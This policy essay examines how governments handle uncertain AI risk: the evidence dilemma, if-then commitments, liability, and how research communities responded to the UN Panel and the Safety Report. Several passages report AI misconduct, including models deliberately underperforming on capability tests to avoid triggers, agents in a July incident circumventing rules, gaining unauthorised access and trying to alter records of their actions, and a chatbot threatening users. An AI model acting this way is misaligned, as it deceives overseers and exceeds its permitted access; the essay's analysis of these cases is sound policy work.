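Governments can't tell in advance which forecasters to trust about catastrophe, but they still have to decide whether to make rules now or wait for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The dilemma rests on the claims that AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence of harm, that rules written too early may be useless or harmful and hard to remove, and that some harms from AI can't be reversed.

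### Is it really a dilemma?

Evidence lags behind AI when the harm is gradual and affects many people slightly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but studies from 2025 still had conflicting results on its effect on jobs. The panel's report for the United Nations cites an American study that found a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young workers in exposed occupations, and a Danish one that found almost no effect.

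Sudden harms produce evidence much sooner than gradual ones. The UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event. Secrecy also causes part of the delay, because companies hold test results and usage data that outsiders would take years to reconstruct. Governments can shorten that part by requiring disclosure.

Early rules can miss their target. Some apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so they don't count the extra computing power that newer models use for each answer. There is less support for the idea that such mistakes become permanent. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it 15 months later. A law is harder to repeal than an executive order, but legislators can give it an expiry date or let a regulator adjust the threshold.

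Some decisions about AI are irreversible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can't recall them or stop people from removing the safeguards. Each release may add only a little risk, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one. Still, an irreversible release doesn't make a disaster inevitable, because an attacker may lack materials or skill. Caution can also cause irreversible harm, for instance if patients die while a useful medical system awaits approval.

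The 2026 edition of the Safety Report gives equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and too late. The UN Panel took the term "evidence dilemma" from the Safety Report but changed the emphasis. Its executive summary warns that by the time policymakers have the evidence for important decisions, "it might be too late to make them". This leaves out the dangers of acting too early, and without them there is no dilemma, because a government that can only lose by waiting should act at once. The panel does recognise such drawbacks elsewhere, for example when it warns that barring minors from all generative AI would also deprive them of useful tools for education and health.

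UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further when he launched the report. He told governments, "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He presented this as a lesson he had drawn himself, as a political leader is entitled to do. But the panel had not compared the downsides of acting and waiting, so the advice was his judgement, not a scientific finding. Readers could easily miss the difference in UN News' *‘The science is here’*, which put his message ahead of the panel's key findings.

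### What a two-year delay can do

Suppose a legislature starts preparing a rule when AI agents can reliably complete half-hour software tasks, as they could in 2025. The table shows the length of task that agents could complete by the time the rule takes effect, at the two doubling rates the UN Panel gives for time horizons.

| Time until the rule takes effect | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
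|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.6 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 5 hours | 32 hours |
| 36 months | 18 hours | 256 hours |

After 24 months, the rule would apply to agents that can handle tasks about 11 or 64 times as long as the tasks its drafters had in mind, depending on the growth rate assumed. If the government first waited a year for better evidence, those multiples would be about 35 or 512. A legislature that relied on the half-hour figure when the 2026 edition came out in February would have been using an outdated figure by May, when METR measured a horizon of just over three hours.

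The calculation doesn't show that the danger grows at the same rate. An agent that can complete a 32-hour software task isn't 64 times as dangerous as one that can complete a half-hour task. The trend may also slow down before the rule is ready.

Despite this calculation, a rule that takes a long time to pass can still be useful. Drafters who write detailed requirements for agents that work for half an hour will probably have to start again, but a duty to report serious incidents applies just as well to agents that work for days. The design of a rule may therefore matter more than how quickly a government can pass it.

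### Commitments that depend on capability

A government or company can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a certain ability, instead of choosing a date to act. In an "if-then commitment", a developer promises to take specific steps if tests show a specific capability. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer would tighten its security and monitor use in real time. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks, and if-then commitments became a central part of those frameworks. Under its framework, Meta won't release a model it rates as "high" risk and will stop developing one it rates as "critical".

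Aid programmes already use triggers successfully. In its report for the United Nations, the panel describes programmes that provide cash or food when forecasts predict a drought or a poor harvest, before families run out of food. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that households then eat more varied diets and skip fewer meals. But these programmes can use long weather records to choose their triggers, and measuring a drought doesn't change it, whereas AI systems may behave differently when tested.

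Some AI models now recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments models have deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. Most triggers depend on such tests, so a model could keep a trigger from being met by underperforming. The developer would then take no action, and everyone who relied on its commitment to act would believe the danger had not arrived, which may be worse than having no commitment.

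Developers can reduce this risk by acting whenever they can't rule out a dangerous ability, as several did in 2025 over biological weapons. This is safer, but it replaces a clear trigger with a judgement about how much doubt is acceptable. They can also set the trigger below the dangerous level. If a company tests its models every six months and the relevant ability doubles every four months, the ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the trigger has to be about a third of the dangerous level. This requires someone to know what the dangerous level is. In the version of Anthropic's framework that Bengio and colleagues describe, the company had not yet defined the levels above level three.

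Enforcement is also weak. Companies set their own thresholds, there are no standard outside audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. A company that stops at its own threshold may lose customers to a less careful rival. Governments could partly fix this by writing triggers into law, but the law would depend on the same tests.

### Scenarios and warning signs

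Governments can also check how a policy would perform in several possible futures, such as the OECD's four scenarios. Hiring specialists who can test AI systems would be useful in all four. A large programme for displaced office workers would be mostly wasted if progress stalled and badly needed if it accelerated. Governments can't decide whether to pay for it without some idea of how likely acceleration is, and the OECD gives no probabilities. In practice, scenario planning tends to favour cheap policies that help a little in every case, and these may be far too weak for the worst one.

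Early-warning indicators, such as how quickly algorithms improve or whether AI can complete month-long research projects, can help officials see which scenario is unfolding. But the warning has to come early enough for them to respond. A ministry that gets six months' notice and needs 24 months to write a rule will be 18 months late unless it has drafted the rule beforehand. Someone also has to act on the warning, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the attack on Hugging Face.

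### Producing evidence and limiting damage

Governments can obtain the missing evidence by requiring companies to report serious incidents and open their models to outside testers, and by protecting employees who reveal dangers. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures, but Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess their effect on risk.

Incident reports are useful only if someone can interpret them, and the UN Panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI. Companies may also leave out embarrassing incidents. A rising count could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that companies have become more honest. Incident reports also offer little protection against a disaster that is not preceded by smaller incidents.

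Resilience measures reduce the damage when prevention fails. Bengio and colleagues group them by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt afterwards. To prepare for an AI-assisted biological attack, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, health agencies can look for early signs of an outbreak, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Much of this spending would be worthwhile even if AI progress stalled, because natural epidemics would still occur.

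There is little evidence on how well such measures would work against harms from AI. A weakness in one system can also cancel out preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

Funding resilience is another problem because everyone shares the benefits, so each company or agency has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund, which is about 0.4% of the computing cost of one leading training run in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of several causes this covers. Resilience also depends on people keeping enough control to recover, so it would help least after a severe loss of control.

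### The dispute over "evidence-based" policy

Researchers who agree that governments need more evidence disagree about what to do in the meantime. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The same year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

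Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might see the documents. Without a rule requiring companies to keep and share such records, the evidence needed to justify that rule may not exist.

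Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation limits how they work, for example by requiring them to register a large model or report an incident. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules immediately. Of the 15 process measures they list, the EU had nine fully in place and five partly in February 2025, while Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one, a national AI institute.

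A calculation with invented numbers shows why a ban needs more evidence than a reporting duty. Suppose AI might cause a loss of $10 billion. A ban that costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent the loss is worthwhile only if the chance of the loss is above 50%. A reporting duty that costs $30 million and cuts that chance by a tenth is worthwhile if the chance is above 3%. The argument for the duty is weaker if reports go unread, because then it prevents nothing.

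Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. A note was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have known about these ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong. The tobacco comparison also has limits. When a cancer doctor urged the US Congress in 1965 to wait for better proof, the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

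Bommasani developed his own position in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. He accepts that evidence and consensus often come slowly, but thinks scientists should pursue them aggressively so that governments don't make policy without them. He considers the Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but not a process for reaching consensus. He thinks no such process exists, so he wants the NeurIPS conference to provide one. The conference relies heavily on AI companies for funding, as he acknowledges, so his proposal would face the same objection about industry influence.

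In practice, the two sides are fairly close. The 2024 article also called for incident reporting and testing, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Casper and Bommasani were both in the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, which may partly explain why its account of the dilemma is even-handed.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about rules that fall between the two kinds. A duty to publish the results of an outside test is a process rule. If a regulator can block a release because of those results, the rule also limits what the developer may do, and Bommasani's higher standard would probably apply. A government that requires publication may find it easier to add the power to block releases later. Casper and colleagues answer that officials would then be acting on evidence, as their critics ask.

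California has since moved towards process rules. In June 2025 a working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), after engaging with Newsom and his staff. The state then adopted SB 53, though the order of events doesn't prove that the report led to the law. SB 53 requires transparency about developers' safety frameworks and incidents, and both sides could support a law like this.

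### What governments have done with the findings

The Safety Report and the UN Panel try to stay out of such disputes by not recommending policies, so that governments with different aims can use the same findings, but both make exceptions. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating risks". The UN Panel calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both ideas may be sensible, but a reader who expects no recommendations could mistake them for scientific findings.

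The panels could give governments more practical help, without choosing a policy, by comparing what a reporting duty and a compulsory outside test would each cost and prevent. The IPCC is a precedent, since one of its three working groups covers ways to limit climate change. For AI, such a comparison would have little evidence to draw on at present. The UN Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that few measure their real-world effects.

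It is hard to show that either panel has changed a government's policy, but the US government clearly set the subject aside at the Paris summit in February 2025, shortly after the first full edition of the Safety Report appeared. Vice President J. D. Vance said there, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and that he wanted to discuss AI's opportunities. Bommasani contrasts this with the 2023 summit, where Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to the full range of AI risks. The change probably had more to do with a US election than with any new evidence.

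The evidence that governments used the report for the India summit in February 2026 is mostly ceremonial. In forewords to the 2026 edition, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the summit would showcase the report, and his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, drew attention to capability thresholds and if-then commitments. Vaishnaw also linked safety to fair access to computing power and data. The forewords show that both governments were willing to promote the findings and that Vaishnaw's office had picked out particular ones, but not that either government changed a policy.

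The UN Panel had a more formal role at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the panel's presentation for the first day, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the meeting as "informed by" the panel's report. Governments had received the report only five days earlier, so few of them can have based their positions on it.

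Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists recurring themes including unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. The panel covers all of these, but most governments were probably concerned about them already. CADE does not list loss of control as a theme. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports a general call for inclusive governance but no specific commitments.

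The meeting's mandate partly explains this. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes the meeting's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, so delegates had no treaty or regulation to decide on. By contrast, Bommasani links the IPCC's reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, for which governments were negotiating specific commitments. Member states could use the UN Panel's findings in a similar way if they agree to negotiate the AI framework that Guterres requested in Bridgetown in November.

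## How have different research communities responded?

Researchers who disagree with a scientific assessment usually publish their reasons. People who expect dangerous AI soon are far more explicit about timing than the assessment panels, while many who study AI's effects on society think the panels prioritize the wrong dangers. Others doubt that AI will change the world as fast as either group expects.

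### AI safety researchers and forecasters

A post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, called the 2024 interim report a good summary and "about as close to a statement of expert consensus" as anyone was likely to get. *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, an article on the Canadian business news site The Logic, summarized the report's conclusion as that the field was moving very fast in an unclear direction.

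Critics call the reports outdated, a point that report writers Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had already conceded in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, discusses timing quite differently from the panels. In *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but that it also might not. He gives a date but no probability, and "might" is as hard to score as the Safety Report's "plausible". The date still sets him apart from most forecasters. The median expert in the spring 2026 survey gave roughly a 20% chance of something similar by 2039, which averages less than 2% a year, and anyone worried about next year probably has a higher figure in mind.

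Bengio also goes further when he speaks for himself. At a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September, he said it was "almost certain" that some AI systems would be smart enough to get through people's defences if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel has made a claim this strong, which supports the complaint that consensus makes a panel more cautious than its most worried members. But governments can already hear Bengio's view from him directly, and they need a panel to tell them how much of it other experts accept.

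Some safety researchers have tried to make progress without estimating when the risks will arrive. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe degrees of loss of control and propose tools that policymakers can use now to prepare for later threats. They connect loss of control to legal frameworks such as California's SB 53 and a bill in the US Senate. Lawmakers therefore need a definition of the term soon, and the two panels have defined it differently.

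*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate subject that needs more research. This is a fair answer to people who want the panels to publish a probability immediately, since researchers are still working on how to estimate one.

### Researchers on AI's social effects

In October 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson of Umeå University made the most detailed criticism of the UN Panel's September brief. They objected to the panel's choice of case, its account of what went wrong, its proposed remedies and its lack of openness. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea of one.

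Some researchers ask why the panel began with the break-in at Hugging Face and why it presented it as a problem of AI agents in particular. They see the break-in as a familiar failure of secure design and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. A panel that treats the case as a new kind of risk will look for new technical answers and may neglect to ask who built the system and what incentives they had to be careful.

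The panel had good reasons to choose this case. It was serious and recent, and outside investigators had published a long account of it. But the panel did not explain the choice, and its July list of likely subjects had included child safety and the environment. If the panel keeps responding to dramatic events, it will tell governments little about harms that build up slowly.

They object mainly to the word "misalignment". They argue that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They complain that the panel shifts blame to the model with phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory stores software packages). A reader could forget that a company decided to run the agents and keep them running.

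Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel interprets what the agents wrote. The panel's brief says that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and don't imply humanlike minds. It then compares some agents' reasoning to a pattern from human psychology and describes agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group's benefit. Tucker and colleagues argue that the agents' text shows only what output is plausible given the training data and the prompt, so nobody should infer intentions from it.

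This warning is useful, but their account of the incident leaves out how much effort the agents put into getting around OpenAI's rule about which flaw to use. OpenAI failed to enforce the rule, but the agents were still not simply doing what the company had asked.

The agents' writing can also be useful evidence even if they have no intentions, because an evaluator only needs to know whether it helps predict what an agent will do next. By METR's figures, at most about a third of the agents that showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions succeeded. Their interest is therefore a warning sign but a poor predictor of whether they will succeed.

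Corporate failure and misalignment are compatible explanations. If a carmaker sells a car with faulty brakes, the company is negligent and the brakes are still faulty. Which explanation people emphasise affects what they try to fix. Better monitoring would probably have stopped the agents in July, which supports Tucker and colleagues. It might not stop more capable agents that were better at hiding their activity, which is the panel's reason for studying the models as well as the company.

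### Would liability be enough?

Tucker and colleagues think governments already have enough grounds to act, because the law can hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. On this view, governments would not have to base their policies on a disputed story about catastrophe. Haoliang Xu of the UN Development Programme had made a similar point at the September meeting. He said that if a person had deliberately broken into a government system, there would be an investigation and legal consequences.

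In its brief, the panel calls civil liability an established way to make those responsible bear some of the costs, but raises difficulties over causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to cover. Tucker and colleagues think the brief pays too little attention to a remedy they call "tried-and-tested".

Very large losses pose the most serious problem for their argument. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected loss is $100 billion, but the company can't pay more than it has, so its own expected cost is only $1 billion. Liability would give it a reason to spend up to $1 billion on removing the risk, a hundredth of what removing it would be worth to everyone else. This problem doesn't arise for harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, where the known damage was limited.

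Legal research partly supports Tucker and colleagues. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, finds that existing corporate liability doctrines can broadly adapt to AI. He also notes that harm to outsiders can lead to claims against a company's directors and officers, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But rules that depend on finding a particular person's mistake work less well as AI systems become more opaque. In the July incident, a court could find human mistakes fairly easily, since staff saw a warning and let the evaluation continue. It might find none if an agent caused harm in a way no employee could have noticed.

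Research ICT Africa's policy brief *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* expresses less confidence in existing law. It treats uncertainty about liability as a key policy problem, because current frameworks don't specifically address harm from AI and responsibility becomes harder to assign as agents spread. "Tried-and-tested" is therefore too strong a description of existing law as it applies to agents, though governments could clarify the law without waiting for any estimate of catastrophic risk.

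### Whose evidence, and whose responsibility?

The complaint about openness goes back to July, when the Umeå group asked the panel to publish its method and its disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, also criticised the panel's use of evidence as inconsistent. The panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on evidence from developers, or from organisations close to them, for its claims about capabilities. The article cites the example of the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete.

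METR, which produces that figure, is not a developer, though it depends on companies for access to unreleased models. The panel could hardly describe the frontier without such sources, but it could mark them and explain how it allows for possible bias, as the Safety Report tries to do with its asterisks. The Umeå group would also like to see summaries of the panel's meetings, the evidence people submit and the panel's replies to expert comments.

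Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks the problem starts with the UN scientific panel's definition of AI. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares it with earlier official definitions and finds that they have gradually stopped mentioning people.

| Definition of AI | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
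| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it; no mention of design |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| UN Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it; no mention of design |

Salvaggio gives sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, as an example of what this conceals. The panel writes that chatbots "developed" it, but he replies that companies strengthened it through training and then released the product. He also finds almost nothing in the report about the people who label training data or moderate content, or their working conditions.

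Salvaggio would like the panel to follow the IPCC, which states plainly that human activity causes global warming. The panel could do this without recommending any policy, because identifying a cause is a scientific finding. It already does so once, where it writes that "design and deployment decisions" are the main drivers of harm, and Salvaggio suggests building the next report on that sentence. The comparison with the IPCC is limited, though, because engineers often don't know what behaviour their training choices will produce. A panel that named only those choices would miss part of the explanation. Salvaggio's article appeared on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about the agents.

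### Do future risks crowd out present harms?

Complaints about how the UN presents AI began before the panel existed. *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor* (Bryson, 2024) responded to a consultation on an earlier UN report. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson objected that the report presented AI as "unknowable and almost ungovernable" and sometimes reduced it to generative systems such as chatbots, which she called economically unproven and unimportant relative to all the other automation in use. The commercial growth of generative systems since then has made that judgement look dated, but her worry that governments will give up on governing something they believe to be unknowable is still relevant.

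Two years later, in July, the Umeå group complained that the UN Panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given much less attention to inequality and other harms from existing systems. The complaint has some weight because the 2026 Safety Report left many of these subjects to the UN Panel. If the panel also treats them briefly, neither will cover them in depth.

However, the panel devoted whole sections of its report to human rights, culture and child safety, and its second brief was about helping countries build their own AI capacity. Present and future risks overlap. For instance, better coverage of languages with little training data would be fairer and strengthen models' protections in those languages. Independent testing and incident reports would also help with both kinds of risk.

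The July article also accuses the panel of dwelling on the weaknesses of untested governance frameworks instead of building on existing ones, such as the EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. It warns that states may turn to arbitrary measures if they come to believe that existing law is useless, citing a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. The panel's report can't have caused this, because it came out in July, and the panel was right that few governance instruments measure their own effects. But the example shows that a government can take drastic action against a developer without going through a legislative process.

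### "AI as normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University also dislike such emergency measures, but for different reasons. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial.

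Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of timing on research into how earlier technologies spread. Scientists first discover a principle, then engineers turn it into useful products, and then people and organisations gradually change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest, because companies have to reorganise and satisfy regulators, and workers have to learn new skills. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades, even if the models improve quickly.

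If they are right, the panels' charts of AI capabilities are little help in predicting when most jobs will change. Suppose forecasters expect AI to be able to do an insurance clerk's work by 2028, and insurers need 20 years to reorganise around it. If AI reached that point three years late, the main effect would come in 2051 instead of 2048. A pensions ministry would learn more from studying how fast insurers change than from the charts.

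It also follows that a disappointing model is no evidence for the theory that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told readers who had adopted the theory because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute it. Rapid change across whole industries would be better evidence against it. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, but that doesn't establish such change, because someone can use a chatbot daily in an office that otherwise works as it did in 2020.

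Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate harm. In a May 2026 essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. The panels' capability trends matter a great deal for misuse, because a criminal can use a model the day it becomes available.

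It offers little protection against active loss of control either. OpenAI had not released the main models behind the July break-in, so nobody had adopted them. Narayanan argues more broadly that being clever doesn't by itself give a system power over the world, an idea reflected in the title of his Ezra Klein Show interview, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). How much a system can do depends partly on what people let it reach. The July agents count somewhat against this, since they gained access that nobody had given them, but they succeeded only because basic precautions were missing. The argument works better for passive loss of control, which requires organisations to hand over decisions first.

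The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts the theory for jobs but not for safety. Thompson argues that AI keeps producing dangers that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm is shown, falls on people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

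They also doubt that such measures would work. Controls on nuclear weapons have been expensive, but they were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The core techniques for building AI are widely known, and a rival state can catch up with the leading models within months. The essay therefore favors spending on resilience and warns that governments that neglect it may end up taking extraordinary measures anyway. Thompson could answer that a few months' delay is valuable if defenders use it. The essay partly accepts this argument, which is why it raises little objection to voluntary testing before release.

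### What would change the sceptics' minds?

Kapoor and Narayanan both helped to write the reports that others find alarming. Kapoor was one of the writers of the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) quotes Kapoor on the previous edition, which he valued for finding agreement among people with "wildly different opinions". He thought even a clear account of their disagreements was helpful, because it showed where more research was needed.

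Kapoor had also argued there that people should judge openly available models by the risk they add to what already exists. In 2023, for example, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed how a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, but Kapoor said all of the information was also on Wikipedia. Under this standard, a model becomes dangerous only once it offers something new, which happens later than a test of its knowledge would indicate. The date is also harder to determine, because evaluators have to compare people who use the model with people who don't.

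Since then the two have made their position more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a large machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the theory holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he doubts that any laboratory result would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes his theory easier to defend, because if AI started to speed up its own development, he could say that the theory no longer applied. It also narrows his dispute with the safety researchers to a question that people can investigate.

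In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a new research organisation that will study whether AI can improve itself and what slows its spread. They expect AI capabilities to keep growing fast, but they see a widening gap between performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers about AI, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

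This is some evidence against an imminent take-off, and it fits the autumn's results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. But reviewers also reject many papers written by people, and the agents will use better models in the next round. STABL plans to repeat the tests regularly, and the results will be more informative if it decides in advance what score would change its founders' minds.

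Critics attack the "normal technology" theory from opposite directions. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, argues that the theory is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the theory wrong, and one could equally say that some people enjoy dramatic predictions. Watters (2026), a critic of AI in schools, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a November talk to educators. The label matters to educators because a school that thinks of AI as normal may never consider whether it wants it.

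### China and the Global South

Fudan University in Shanghai published one of the warmest responses to the UN Panel's first report. Its analysis, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the panel for replacing competing opinions with shared evidence and for putting developing countries at the centre of the discussion. It mentions loss of control only as one of several problems with agents, alongside cyberattacks and unclear responsibility. It gives more space to who has computing power, data and influence over standards, and presents Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek as a contribution to other countries.

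The analysis's list of subjects that need more attention, which is more revealing than its praise, includes public computing power, chip export controls, taxes and social security, and ways to settle liability and verify facts after agents cause damage. Export controls are an obvious Chinese interest, but many poorer countries would benefit from public computing power. The analysis doesn't represent all Chinese opinion. The Chinese scientists who met Western colleagues in Beijing in 2024 were worried enough about loss of control to propose red lines.

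The Umeå group and Fudan's analysts view the panel's funding differently. The Umeå group finds it awkward that three rich governments and a fund with roots in the technology industry pay for a panel that warns about concentrated power. The Fudan analysts call the same arrangement a realistic basis for cooperation between rich and poor countries, provided that the donors share skills and control as well as money. On timing, they address both risks in the evidence dilemma, while Guterres addressed only one. They advise governments not to wait until problems are fully exposed, but also not to act hastily without shared evidence.

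Almost all the responses raise concerns about language. Developers train and test their models in very few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and the Fudan analysis stresses that this affects health care, education and public services. The Umeå group concludes that people are being asked to adapt to AI when AI should adapt to them. On the United Nations page for the report, Amandeep Singh Gill says that the panel has put such inequalities on the record, "independently verified". This is an overstatement, because no outside review has been reported.

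Access to AI may also leave a country dependent on whoever provides it. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the UN's plans, including a proposed Global AI Fund, would free countries from relying on foreign models and cloud services. In India, official policy language now links safety to access. A statement on the 2026 Safety Report carried by the news agency AAP ties safety to inclusion and institutional readiness, and criticizes the continued shortage of quantitative benchmarks for risk management.

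Concern about advanced AI extends beyond rich countries to Africa. Research ICT Africa warns of "imminent dangers" from AI agents. It also rejects the common approach of sorting AI systems into fixed risk levels, because agents adapt after a regulator has classified them. At the September meeting in New York, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said that countries that use AI should help set its safety requirements alongside those that develop it. ChinaTechNews also reports that Canada's ambassador suggested countries that use AI could combine their markets and refuse unsafe products, which could give them some leverage.

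In Latin America, the digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026) calls the panel's function indispensable, because decisions about human rights shouldn't depend on what companies say about themselves. But it argues that scientific consensus alone can't hold anyone accountable, since scientists have to move carefully while communities are already being harmed. The National Human Rights Commission of Lebanon also treated the panel's September brief as a human rights matter in *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026).

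The consultations before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, according to Brookings. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This is only a rough guide to how widely priorities differ, because people who send in submissions aren't a representative sample, and "safety" could mean protection from a biased hiring program or from an uncontrollable agent. Still, the result suggests that a minister who asks for computing power may not be speaking for the country's researchers and campaigners.

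### Facts, timing and priorities

These communities often argue about several things at once, and evidence can help with only some of them.

| Disagreement | Kind | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does an agent's written reasoning predict what it will do? | Fact | Comparing reasoning with later actions in many records |
| Can existing liability law deal with harm from agents? | Fact | Court cases, and estimates of what companies could pay |
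| Do attackers or defenders gain more from new models? | Fact | Counts of software flaws fixed and exploited after each release |
| When might AI speed up its own development? | Timing | Repeated tests on open-ended research |
| How soon will AI change most jobs? | Timing | Data on how organisations reorganise their work |
| Which harms should a panel study first? | Priorities | Published reasons for the choice |
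| Who should set safety requirements? | Priorities | Negotiation between governments |

The factual disputes are narrower than the tone of the articles suggests. Tucker and colleagues and the UN Panel agree on most of what happened in July, including OpenAI's neglect of basic security. They disagree about what the agents' behaviour means for more capable systems, and further investigation of the models could narrow that disagreement.

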